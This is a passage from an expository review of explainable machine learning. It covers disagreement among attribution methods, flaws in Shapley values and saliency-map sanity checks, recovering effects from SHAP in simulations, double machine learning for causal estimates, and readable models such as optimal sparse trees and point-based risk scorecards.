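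On photographs, agreement between methods depended on the size of the pieces they scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored patches of pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes for several noisy copies of an image, both scored individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

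Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the COMPAS data, plain slopes agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each slope by the feature's value, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Such disagreement can occur even in the linear model f = 2x₁ + x₂. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 5, the slopes are 2 and 1, while the features' shares of the output, measured from zero, are 2 and 5. The slopes rank x₁ higher and the shares rank x₂ higher, though both are faithful to the model. Krishna and colleagues suggest that more complex models increase disagreement because each method may go wrong in its own way. That is plausible, but we cannot tell from a count of disagreements whether they come from such errors or from differences in what the methods measure.

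Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers. In 86 percent of the responses, participants did not know what to do or relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, rather than working out which method answered their question. When KernelSHAP was one of the two methods, they chose it 67 percent of the time. People can also manipulate explanations, so users have further reason to check one that comes from an interested party.

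Attributions can disagree about a single model, and their feature rankings can also differ between equally good models when features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, in that case, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### Credit for features that cannot change the answer

Another criticism of Shapley values comes from logic. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, consider sets of features whose values guarantee a prediction whatever values the other features take. They include only sets from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one of these sets and *irrelevant* otherwise.

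In one example, a model has three features that can each be 0 or 1. It outputs x₂ if x₁ is 1, and x₃ if x₁ is 0. When x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, the output is 0. The values of x₁ and x₂ guarantee this output whatever x₃ is, so x₃ is irrelevant. If all eight possible inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.5, and the exact Shapley values are −0.25 for x₁, −0.375 for x₂ and +0.125 for x₃, so the irrelevant feature still receives a nonzero attribution.

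The credit for x₃ comes from the orders in which x₃ is added before x₁. Before x₁ is added, it could still be 0, so learning that x₃ is 1 raises the average output. Shapley's dummy property doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees zero credit only to a feature that adds nothing to *any* group.

To see how common such results are, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, examined every function that turns four yes–no features into a yes or no, except the two whose answer never changes. They computed the Shapley values for all 16 inputs to each of the remaining 65,534 functions.

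| Result | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest value of all | 1.90% | 0.16% |

In one decision tree with the last problem, the irrelevant feature had a value of 0.172 and the three relevant features each had a value of −0.120. Results this bad are rare in the table. The count also treats every possible function as equally likely, so it shows that these problems can occur but not how often they affect trained models.

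*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that the result depends on one definition of an explanation. Counting only the guaranteeing sets with the fewest features as explanations would not help, because any feature that is irrelevant under the original definition is also irrelevant under this one. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) show that the problem also occurs when a model predicts a number rather than a yes–no answer. In their example with two features, one feature guarantees the prediction by itself but has a Shapley value of 0, while the other has a value of 0.25.

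By then, the critics had concluded that Shapley's formula was not the problem. Létoffé and colleagues keep the formula but change the game, so that a group of features scores 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the three-feature example, x₁ and x₂ then get 0.5 each and x₃ gets 0. The new values can be far harder to compute, even for some kinds of model whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute.

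To get an approximation with less computation, Létoffé and colleagues ran the ordinary SHAP software on a modified model that output 1 if the original prediction stayed the same and 0 if it changed. They tried this on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases. The modified version never did, though they warn that it could on other models. *The Explanation Game* (2025) recommends abandoning the existing SHAP scores where rigour matters most, but keeping Shapley values with a new definition of the game.

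Unlike the ordinary values, the repaired ones are never negative, so they show which features keep a prediction from changing but not which ones raised or lowered it. The ordinary value of +0.125 for x₃ is a correct average of how the expected output changes as the features become known, but many readers would wrongly conclude from it that changing x₃ would change this particular output.

### Heat maps from untrained networks

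Software usually displays an attribution for a photograph as a heat map, with the pixels that matter most in the brightest colours. A heat map for a picture of a bird looks convincing if the bright area covers the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, can produce a very similar picture. They proposed two tests of whether a heat map depends on the model at all.

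In one test, researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the attribution map each time. A faithful map should change, because the network loses what it has learned. Plain gradient maps changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the network's last layer of image filters. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals while working backwards through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

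In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. This network had learned no general connection between images and labels. When a network had memorised random labels for handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, which preserves the shape of the image. But the randomisation scrambled the signs of the shares almost immediately. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports later work in which integrated gradients passed the test once the comparison included the signs.

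The sanity-check result for Guided Backpropagation also depended on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observed that when a handwritten digit is on a blank background, the digit is the only thing a map can highlight, whether or not the network has been trained. They therefore erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. Guided Backpropagation then produced clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, which determined the correct answer, while an untrained network's maps highlighted both objects.

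Binder and colleagues also found problems with the scoring. The test rewards any change in the map, so a map of random noise gets an excellent score. A faithful map should also keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should stay dark in the maps made before and after randomization.

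Researchers compared the randomisation test with one that replaces patches of a photograph with blurred copies, starting with the patches that the map marks as most important. If the map is good, the network's confidence should fall quickly. Guided Backpropagation did substantially better on this test than plain slopes or integrated gradients, the reverse of their order under randomisation. Randomisation can detect a method whose maps don't depend on the model, but it is a poor way to rank methods that pass. Researchers still use it as a routine check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

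### Training models for the test

Blurring or masking part of an input has the same weakness as shuffling a column: it can produce inputs unlike any in the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this problem into its definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions:

- *Agreement*: the attribution predicts the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, within a stated margin of error.
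- *Validity*: the model's training prepared it for inputs changed in that way.

By this standard, plain gradients fail on agreement because they describe tiny changes, while people usually make large ones, such as deleting a word. Methods that delete or mask inputs fail on validity if the model never saw masked inputs in training. The proposed fix is to include masked text in training. This makes the test fairer, but it requires control over training, so it cannot be applied to a model that someone else has already built.

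An explanation can also reproduce the right output for the wrong reason. Some methods search for a mask that hides most of a photograph without changing the network's answer. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) warns that the network may reach that answer through different internal calculations on the masked image. The study therefore compares these calculations for the masked and original images. It also checks whether a mask can produce evidence for an object from a completely black image.

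*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attributions by artificially strengthening 116 recurring patterns in a language model's internal activity and measuring the effects. With a linear model of these patterns, the sizes of the SHAP values had a correlation of 0.26 with the sizes of the effects, but their signs had a correlation of −0.05 with the directions of the effects, which is indistinguishable from zero. The linear model's own weights predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41. When a small neural network replaced the linear model, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted size moderately well, with a correlation of about 0.28, but did not predict direction.

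## Whether the numbers recover known effects in the data

A faithful attribution describes a model correctly, but researchers often want to learn about the customers, patients or houses the data describe. Some use boosted trees with SHAP in place of regression and report the SHAP values as the effects of the features. If those values regularly matched the true effects, the models would no longer be black boxes in the sense that matters most to a scientist. The most direct way to test whether they match is with simulated data.

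### What has to go right

A number computed from a model is true of the world only if three conditions hold:

- The model matches the data-generating process.
- The explanation matches the model.
- The number is the quantity that the researcher wanted to know.

Suppose the real process is 3 + 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. For a learner that can only add up straight-line effects, the best available model is −1 + 4x₁ + 3x₂. For the case x₁ = 4, x₂ = 1, the exact Shapley values are +8 and −3 for this model, but +7 and −4 for the real formula. The explanation is faithful to the model, so the difference comes entirely from the model. Even if the learner had found the real formula, −4 would be the wrong number for a researcher who wanted to know how the outcome changes when x₂ rises by one unit, since that change is +5.

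Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, made this kind of comparison into a general definition. They imagine a perfect model, which gives the true average outcome for every combination of feature values. The perfect model's partial dependence curve is the true curve, and a trained model's curve is an estimate of it. At any value of the feature, the estimate's expected squared error is

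(average height of the curve − true height)² + variance of the height

where the average and the variance are taken over all the training sets that the process might have produced. The first term is the squared bias, the error that would remain even after averaging many trained models, for example because the learner cannot represent an interaction. The variance measures how much the curve changes from one training set to the next. Computing the curve from a limited number of cases adds a further error. The same breakdown applies to permutation importance.

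The additive model in the example has no bias in its partial dependence on x₁. Its line is 5 + 4x₁, the same as the real formula's, but its attributions are wrong. A model can therefore be accurate enough to estimate one quantity but not another.

Sometimes there is no true partial dependence curve to recover, because it may require the average outcome for an impossible combination of features, such as a person who is two metres tall and weighs four kilograms. Molnar and colleagues note that versions of these methods that use only realistic combinations avoid the problem.

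Molnar and colleagues use records of 918 heart patients to illustrate the practical difficulty. A random forest predicts heart disease slightly better than logistic regression, with average squared errors of 0.125 and 0.130, so a researcher chooses the forest and plots predicted risk against age. The curve rises, with a small bump at about 55. The bump could be a fact about heart disease or an accident of this sample. To find out, the researcher has to retrain the forest on resampled data and see whether the bump reappears. Recomputing the curve from the same forest would not help, because every version would describe the same fitted model. Resampled data sets share many patients, so their curves look more alike than curves from new patients would. Molnar and colleagues widen their margins of error to compensate.

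*xplainfi* (2026), a paper on software for measuring feature importance, distinguishes a feature's importance to one fitted model, to the learner that produced the model, and in the data-generating process. A narrow margin of error for importance to the fitted model is little evidence of the feature's importance in the data-generating process.

### Starting from the question

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, recommend starting with a question about the world and only then choosing an explanation method. They divide the work into five steps:

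1. State the question as a statistical quantity.
2. Check that a perfect model could answer it.
3. Choose a calculation that gives the right answer for a perfect model and nearly the right answer for a nearly perfect one.
4. Carry out the calculation on the trained model with the available data.
5. Estimate how far off the result might be.

In their example, Freiesleben and colleagues estimate how pupils' expected mathematics grade varies with their grade in Portuguese, using data from schools in Portugal, where grades run from 0 to 20. A linear regression on the Portuguese grade alone gives a coefficient of 0.77, with a 95 percent interval from 0.63 to 0.91. A neural network that uses all the features cuts the average squared error on test data from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights corresponds to the 0.77. They therefore average the network's predictions across pupils with the same Portuguese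 grade.

The resulting curve rises mainly between grades 8 and 17. The margins of error are narrow in that range and wide outside it, partly because very few pupils scored below 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network, which changes with the training data, and little from the averaging.

The margins depend on the strong assumption that the learner is unbiased, meaning that networks trained on many different samples would be right on average. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that nobody can test this. If every network smooths away the same real bend in the curve, retraining will produce close agreement and a narrow interval around the wrong answer.

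### From a share to a coefficient

A SHAP value is in units of the outcome and applies to one case, while a regression coefficient is in units of the outcome per unit of the feature. In a linear model, dividing a feature's SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean gives the coefficient.

In the running example, x₁ is 4, its mean is 2 and its share is +7. Dividing the share by the distance from the mean gives 7 / (4 − 2) = 3.5. The slope at this case is 3 and the average slope over all cases is 4, so 3.5 is neither of the numbers a researcher would probably want.

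To see where it comes from, write u for x₁ − 2 and z for x₂ − 2. The formula becomes

f = 13 + 4u + 3z + uz

The Shapley calculation gives x₁ all of 4u and half of uz, because it splits the product evenly. Dividing by u leaves 4 + z/2, while the true slope is 4 + z.

| x₂ | True slope of x₁ | Coefficient derived from the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
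| 4 | 6 | 5 |

The derived coefficients have the right average and the right order, but they vary only half as much as the true slopes. This happens even with a perfect model and exact Shapley values, so more data would not help.

The division also magnifies errors for cases near the mean. If a share is wrong by 0.1 and the feature is 0.05 from its mean, the derived coefficient is wrong by 2. For a curved effect, the coefficient can even have the wrong sign. If f = x² and x is spread evenly from −2 to 2, the share at x = 1 is −1/3, because the prediction of 1 is below the average of 4/3. Dividing by the distance from the mean gives −1/3, although the curve is rising there with a slope of 2. A plot of the shares against x would show the U-shape.

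Li solved the split-product problem for one important kind of interaction, between a feature and a location. *GeoShapley* treats a location's coordinates as a single player in the game and calculates its interaction with each feature separately. If x₂ stood for location in the running example, x₁ would have a main effect of +8 and an interaction of −2 with location. Adding the two and dividing by 2 gives 3, the true slope for this case.

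### Simulations that recovered the effects

Geography is a good field for comparisons because it already had regressions designed for effects that vary from place to place. In a 2022 study, Li simulated datasets with known spatial effects and used SHAP to explain boosted trees trained on them. The results closely resembled those of two established methods, a spatial lag model and multi-scale geographically weighted regression (MGWR), which estimates separate coefficients for different places.

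*GeoShapley* contains a harder test. Li placed 2,500 points on a 50-by-50 grid and built the outcome from five parts: an effect of location alone, two features whose slopes changed across the map, one feature with a constant slope of 2, and one with a U-shaped effect. The features were independent. Li first applied the method to the true formula, and it recovered all five parts exactly, so any errors in the next stage would come from what the models had learned.

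Li then added noise to the outcome, trained seven models and explained each of them. The noise limited R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model accounts for, to 0.975.

| Model | R² | What the explanation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.757 | Constant slopes only |
| Random forest | 0.906 | Rough and noisy versions of some effects |
| MGWR | 0.943 | Varying slopes and the straight line, but not the U-shape |
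| Boosted trees | 0.964 | All the effects, fairly accurately |
| Support vector machine | 0.969 | All the effects, almost perfectly |
| Gaussian process | 0.971 | All the effects, almost perfectly |
| Neural network | 0.971 | All the effects, almost perfectly |

The MGWR figure comes from the data the model was fitted to, and the others come from held-out data. The neural network gave a better picture of the process than either regression. But many researchers would be satisfied with an R² of 0.906, and the random forest that achieved it misrepresented the effects. We can tell how much it missed only because the ceiling is known to be 0.975, and with real data nobody knows the ceiling. Li judged recovery by comparing maps and curves and did not score it. The test conditions were also favourable, with independent features, little noise and no missing variables.

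Orsini, Moore and Wolk (2022), in *Interaction Analysis Based on Shapley Values and Extreme Gradient Boosting*, used real health records from 47,770 Swedish men and women to simulate studies in which a healthy diet was associated with a lower risk of death, more so for women. They measured the association with an odds ratio, which is below 1 when the odds of dying are lower with a healthy diet than without one. The true ratio was always 0.75 for men, and it was 0.70, 0.65 or 0.60 for women. They simulated each of the three scenarios 1,000 times.

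To get an odds ratio from boosted trees, they averaged the SHAP values for diet among people with a healthy diet, subtracted the average for people without one, and exponentiated the difference. They did this separately for men and women. The table shows how often each method correctly found that the association was stronger among women.

| True odds ratio, men and women | Boosted trees with SHAP | Logistic regression |
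|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.70 | 86% | 93% |
| 0.75 and 0.65 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.75 and 0.60 | 100% | 100% |

The regression had an advantage because the researchers had included a product term for the interaction between diet and sex. The trees captured the interaction without such a term, which a regression could not have done.

However, guessing at random would give the right direction half the time. In the first scenario, a standard significance test on the regression detected the interaction in only 28 percent of the simulated studies. SHAP values would show some difference between men and women even if none existed, and by themselves they do not show whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

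The SHAP-based odds ratios also tended to be too close together. On the real records, the regression gave 0.75 for men and 0.70 for women, while SHAP gave 0.74 and 0.72. Orsini and colleagues point out that the two methods measure mathematically different things, and the even split of interactions explains most of the gap. Halving the difference between 0.75 and 0.70 on the logarithmic scale gives about 0.74 and 0.71. A researcher who read the SHAP-based ratios as regression estimates would get the direction of the difference right but underestimate its size.

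### Adding margins of error

Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, tried to supply the missing margins of error. Most earlier methods give a margin for the SHAP values of one fixed model, ignoring the possibility that the model itself is wrong. Their method, RuleSHAP, first uses a random forest to generate thousands of short rules, such as "x₁ is above 0.5 and x₃ is above 0.8". A Bayesian regression then combines the rules with ordinary linear terms and shrinks most of the coefficients towards zero, producing thousands of plausible sets of coefficients instead of a single best one. RuleSHAP computes Shapley values for each set, which gives a range for every feature of every person.

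They tested it on data from the formula

y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

and added irrelevant features. The features had a correlation of 0.3, and noise made up about 80 percent of the variation in y, which is far closer to medical data than Li's simulation was. In small samples, RuleSHAP was the best of the methods at recovering the straight-line effects of x₄ and x₅ and at giving irrelevant features no effect, but it missed the U-shaped effect of x₃. In larger samples it recovered x₃ too, and did as well as the other methods or better. Shapley values from an ordinary random forest remained inaccurate even in the largest samples, of 5,000 cases.

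In another experiment, with 100 repetitions at each sample size, RuleSHAP produced false effects for irrelevant features less often than two other Bayesian methods. But RuleSHAP is slow. On a computing cluster, one analysis took about six hours for 1,000 cases and almost five days for 5,000, though Spadaccini and colleagues used more sampling than most analyses would need.

RuleSHAP is a new model, so it cannot provide uncertainty margins for an already trained neural network or forest. Its results show that Shapley values can summarise real effects with reliable uncertainty margins when the underlying model was designed for that purpose.

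### Good averages and bad cases

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5 percent treated explanations of a model as facts about the data. Such a paper might take "the model predicts more departures among customers with high bills" to mean "high bills make customers leave". The share was lower in leading journals, at 16.1 percent.

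To see how often the step is safe, they simulated 81 data sets of 5,000 cases each. They varied the number of features, the correlation between features, the number of curved effects and the number of interactions, with three settings for each. For every data set they tried many kinds of model and kept the most accurate. They then gave the explanations two scores:

- *Direction*: if one feature of a case changes, do its attribution and the true outcome move the same way? The score is the fraction of such changes for which they do.
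- *Strength*: do the average sizes of the attributions put the features in the right order? The score is a rank correlation with the order obtained by applying the same explanation method to the true formula.

Both scores were high on average, and SHAP generally did better than LIME on direction. But in the worst data sets, SHAP's score for strength fell to a rank correlation of about 0.5, which means that several features were well out of place. LIME's score for direction also fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

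The strength score compares SHAP on the model with SHAP on the true formula, so it cannot detect the halved interactions described above. Low scores must come mainly from models that learned the wrong relationships, even though these were the most accurate models available.

More accurate models gave better explanations. Among models with test accuracies between 70 and 90 percent, each extra 5 percentage points was associated with a rise of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction score. But high accuracy did not guarantee a good explanation, because models with similar accuracy can rely on different features, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each data set, all within 3 percentage points of one another in accuracy, and ranked the features by SHAP in each. In one data set, the same feature ranked first out of 20 in one model and 11th in another.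 That was an extreme case. On average, a feature's highest and lowest ranks differed by about a tenth of the number of features, or two places out of 20.

Correlation between features made the known effects harder to recover than any other property they varied, because a model can use one correlated feature in place of another. This helps reconcile their results with Li's, whose features were independent and whose best models had almost reached the maximum possible accuracy. A researcher with real data can measure the correlations but usually cannot tell how close a model is to that maximum.

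Wang and colleagues therefore propose a check that does not require knowing the truth. The researcher trains several different models of nearly equal accuracy, ranks the features in each by the average size of their SHAP values, and calculates how well the rankings agree. Across the simulated data sets, this agreement had a correlation of 0.792 with SHAP's strength score. Agreement between the models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.088 with that score, since two models can make the same predictions from different features.

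The check takes little effort and is worth doing, but it is better at casting doubt on an explanation than at confirming one. It predicted the direction score only weakly (correlation 0.326). Ten models that all lack the same important variable may also agree closely and all be wrong. Averaging the ten models' explanations improved SHAP's direction scores somewhat, but the worst cases remained.

Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should use SHAP and LIME to generate hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study that used SHAP to find features that might affect whether restaurants survive, and then estimated their effects with a method designed for causal questions.

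### An association is not a cause

Even a perfectly recovered association may not show what would happen if someone changed a feature. For example, when Spadaccini and colleagues applied RuleSHAP to data on 10,000 people from a Dutch health study, they found that smoking was associated with *lower* blood pressure. A linear regression on the same data found the same association, as had earlier studies. One suggested explanation is a systematic error in measuring smokers' blood pressure. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that the association is in the data, but it is not evidence that smoking lowers blood pressure.

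A small example shows how this can happen with no measurement error. Suppose that the severity of an illness, u, affects both the dose of a drug, x, and the length of a hospital stay, y, with all three measured from their averages:

x = u + e  
y = 2u

Here e is random variation in prescribing, and u and e follow bell curves of the same width. The dose does not appear in the formula for y, so changing the dose would not change y. But if nobody recorded severity, the best prediction of y from the dose is x itself, because a high dose is a sign of severe illness. A model that makes this prediction has a slope of 1, and dividing its SHAP value by the dose's distance from the mean also gives 1. All three conditions for recovering the association hold, even though the dose has no causal effect on y.

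If the hospital had recorded severity, a perfect model would predict 2u and the dose would get a marginal share of zero. But adding features does not always help. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. A model that includes blood pressure after treatment can predict strokes without using the drug. The drug then gets a marginal share of zero even though it prevents strokes.

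Freiesleben and colleagues make the same distinction for the Portuguese pupils. Their curve shows what mathematics grade to expect from a pupil with a given grade in Portuguese, but not whether extra Portuguese lessons would improve anyone's mathematics. They also warn that many papers on explanation and causality concern the effect of an input on the model's *prediction*, as the causal argument for marginal SHAP values did. That effect is real, but it is not an effect on the outcome being predicted.

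A partial dependence curve does show a causal effect if the model predicts the true average outcome and the other features meet the "back-door criterion". Roughly, those features must account for everything that influences both the feature and the outcome, and must not include any consequences of the feature. Deciding whether they do requires knowing how the data arose, which cannot be learned from the model or its test error.

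### What double machine learning does instead

*Machine learning in policy evaluation* (2019) notes that most machine learning methods cannot readily estimate causal effects by themselves, but they can solve prediction problems that arise in estimating those effects. Double machine learning uses them this way. The researcher chooses one effect to estimate before training the models, and nobody has to interpret them.

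The simplest version assumes that the outcome equals β times the treatment, plus some unknown function of the other features, plus noise. The aim is to estimate β:

1. Train a model to predict the outcome from the other features, leaving out the treatment.
2. Train a second model to predict the treatment from the same features.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, which leaves the part that the other features do not explain.
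4. Regress the leftover outcome on the leftover treatment. The slope is the estimate of β.

In the hospital example with severity recorded, the first model predicts the stay perfectly, so the leftover outcome is zero. The leftover dose is e, the random variation in prescribing. The slope is therefore zero, which is correct.

Using two models makes the result less sensitive to the mistakes of either. *Assumption-lean inference for generalised linear model parameters* (2020) explains that the remaining error depends on the product of the two models' errors, which usually shrinks much faster than either error alone. If both errors are 0.1, their product is only 0.01. A researcher who took an effect from one flexible model would not have this protection. According to *Pulling back the curtain* (2025), a guide for epidemiologists, this kind of uncorrected error generally makes margins of error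 invalid when researchers use machine learning.

For a treatment that people either receive or do not, Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, describe methods that estimate the average difference between everyone receiving it and nobody receiving it. One of these methods averages the following quantity over all the people in the study:

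m₁ − m₀ + A(Y − m₁)/p − (1 − A)(Y − m₀)/(1 − p)

Here Y is the person's outcome, and A is 1 if the person received the treatment and 0 otherwise. One model predicts the outcomes with and without treatment, m₁ and m₀, and another predicts the probability of treatment, p. Suppose a treated patient has predicted outcomes of 10 and 7, an actual outcome of 12 and a treatment probability of 0.5. The predicted difference is 3, and the correction adds (12 − 10)/0.5 = 4, so this patient contributes 7. Over a large sample, the corrections average out to zero if the outcome model is right and cancel the outcome model's errors if the treatment model is right, so the estimate approaches the true effect if either model is right.

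Flexible models can memorise their training data, so researchers split the data into parts and make predictions for each part with models trained on the others. This procedure is called cross-fitting.

Double machine learning still requires assumptions about the world. The recorded features must account for all the common causes of treatment and outcome, and people with any given set of features must have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not. Each person's recorded outcome must also be the one that their treatment would produce. If a hospital never recorded severity, double machine learning would get the effect of the dose wrong too.

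Weckstein and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data that satisfied the assumptions. In a simple simulation, where ordinary regressions supplied the predictions, the average bias was 0.3 percent of the true effect, and the 95 percent intervals contained that effect 96 percent of the time. In a harder simulation, the researchers could see only distorted versions of the common causes. With 5,000 cases, the bias was nearly 30 percent with regressions, 8 to 10 percent with combinations of several learners, and less than 2 percent with the pretrained network TabPFN, the least readable of these models.

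Sample size still mattered. With 200 cases and no cross-fitting, TabPFN's intervals contained the true effect only 66 percent of the time, even in the simple simulation. Weckstein and colleagues suspect the network was memorising who had received the treatment.

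## Models that can be read directly

The explanation methods described so far all start from a model that nobody can read. An analyst can avoid many of their problems by training a readable model instead, if one predicts well enough. Breiman thought one usually would not. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman judged readable models by two weak examples: linear models and the trees produced by CART, a tree-growing method he co-invented.

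A linear model's score must change by the same amount for every extra year of age, which is rarely accurate. The risk that someone will commit another crime, for example, falls with age and then levels off. A decision tree can represent this pattern, but CART does not search for the best tree.

### Searching for the best small tree

CART builds a tree from the top. It tries every possible question on all the training cases, keeps the one that best separates the outcomes, and repeats this within each of the two resulting groups. The algorithm is called greedy because it never goes back to change an earlier question.

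Suppose the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two conditions, A and B, holds, and each condition holds for a random half of the cases. Asking about A alone doesn't help predict the outcome, because half the cases get a "yes" whether or not A holds. A greedy algorithm therefore gains nothing by starting with A, although asking about A and then B would classify every case correctly. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) proved that on some data greedy trees do barely better than a coin flip while their own method is almost perfect. The gap is smaller on real data. In studies they cite, the best possible trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on average, and up to 10 points more accurate on some datasets.

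Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, give every possible tree a score, and look for the tree with the lowest:

score = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

A leaf is an endpoint of the tree, and λ is the penalty for each leaf. If λ is 0.01, the perfect tree for A and B has four leaves and scores 0.04. A tree with no splits has one leaf and scores 0.51. Splitting only on A worsens the score to 0.52, so an algorithm that requires improvement at every step would stop before it found the perfect tree. CART uses a similar penalty, but according to *Branches* (2024), only when it prunes a tree it has already grown.

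There are too many possible trees to check them all. With ten yes–no features, there are 1,000 trees up to two questions deep, 5.3 million up to three, and about 9 × 10²⁰ up to four. Hu and colleagues avoid checking most of them by using branch and bound. For a partly built tree, the algorithm adds the errors in the leaves that will stay as they are to the penalty for all the leaves so far. Further questions cannot reduce that total. Suppose λ is 0.005 and the best score so far is 0.35. If a partial tree has five leaves, and the finished ones already misclassify 33 percent of the cases, no tree built from it can score below 0.355, so the algorithm can discard all of those trees without checking them. When it finishes, it has proved that no tree scores better on the training data, though another tree might do better on new cases.

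The search can be slow. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* uses the term "interpretability tax" for the extra training time that such methods need. Babbar and colleagues reduced this time by searching thoroughly near the top of the tree, where a bad question does the most harm, and splitting greedily lower down. On a set of bike-rental records, this took about 10 seconds instead of about 1,000. These methods also need yes–no features, so the analyst has to turn a number such as age into questions like "under 21?". The resulting tree is the best only for those questions.

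### Adding up points

Doctors use scorecards much like the one Hoadley built for lenders, with small whole numbers of points and a total that converts into a risk. One called CHADS₂ estimates the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. A panel of experts chose its points, but a computer can also learn them from data. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, produced this card for patients who were having a breast lesion biopsied:

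| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 |
| Irregular shape | +4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | +2 |
| Aged 60 or over | +3 |

The risk that the lesion is malignant follows from the total:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(total − 2) / 3.28))

A 50-year-old with an oval, circumscribed lesion has −2 − 5 = −7 points and a risk of 6.0 percent. A 65-year-old with the same kind of lesion has −4 points and a risk of 13.8 percent. If the lesion is irregular instead of oval, the 50-year-old has −1 points and a risk of 28.6 percent, and the 65-year-old has 2 points and a risk of 50.0 percent. The three points for age add about 8 percentage points of risk when the lesion is oval and 21 when it is irregular, but they multiply the odds by 2.5 in both cases.

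The traditional way to make a card is to fit a logistic regression and round its coefficients, which can discard much of what the regression learned. In an example from Liu and colleagues, coefficients of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Doubling them before rounding gives 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which preserves more of the differences. FasterRisk first searches for a small set of features that predicts well, then swaps features to find other sets that do nearly as well. For each set, it tries many multipliers and rounds the coefficients one at a time, keeping the loss of fit small.

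*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) uses a slower method that can prove no other card within the user's limits, such as five features and small whole numbers, performs better on the training data. If the card still predicts badly, the user knows that the limits are too strict and a longer search would not help.

FasterRisk also produced a second card from the same patients. It drops the points for an oval shape and adds one point for being 45 or over. The two cards rank patients about equally well. Given one malignant and one benign lesion from the held-out data, the first card scores the malignant one higher about 85 percent of the time and the second about 86 percent. But the second card puts the 65-year-old's risk at 21.9 percent, compared with 13.8 percent on the first. Anyone can check the arithmetic on either card, but that does not help a doctor decide which card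 to believe.

### Curves instead of coefficients

The second card gives no points for age below 45, one from 45 to 59 and four from 60, so its points trace a rough curve. A generalised additive model takes this further and gives every feature a curve of its own:

score = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each f can be drawn as a chart. A person can make a prediction by hand by reading a number off each chart and adding up the numbers. These numbers are an exact attribution, so nobody has to estimate one afterwards.

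Statisticians had such models in the 1980s, well before Breiman wrote, but usually fitted them with smooth curves that could miss sudden jumps. These models also left out interactions between features. Newer versions include interactions for selected pairs of features, each shown in a chart like a heat map. A model with a joint chart for x₁ and x₂ can match the formula 3 + 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ exactly, which is impossible with a separate curve for each feature.

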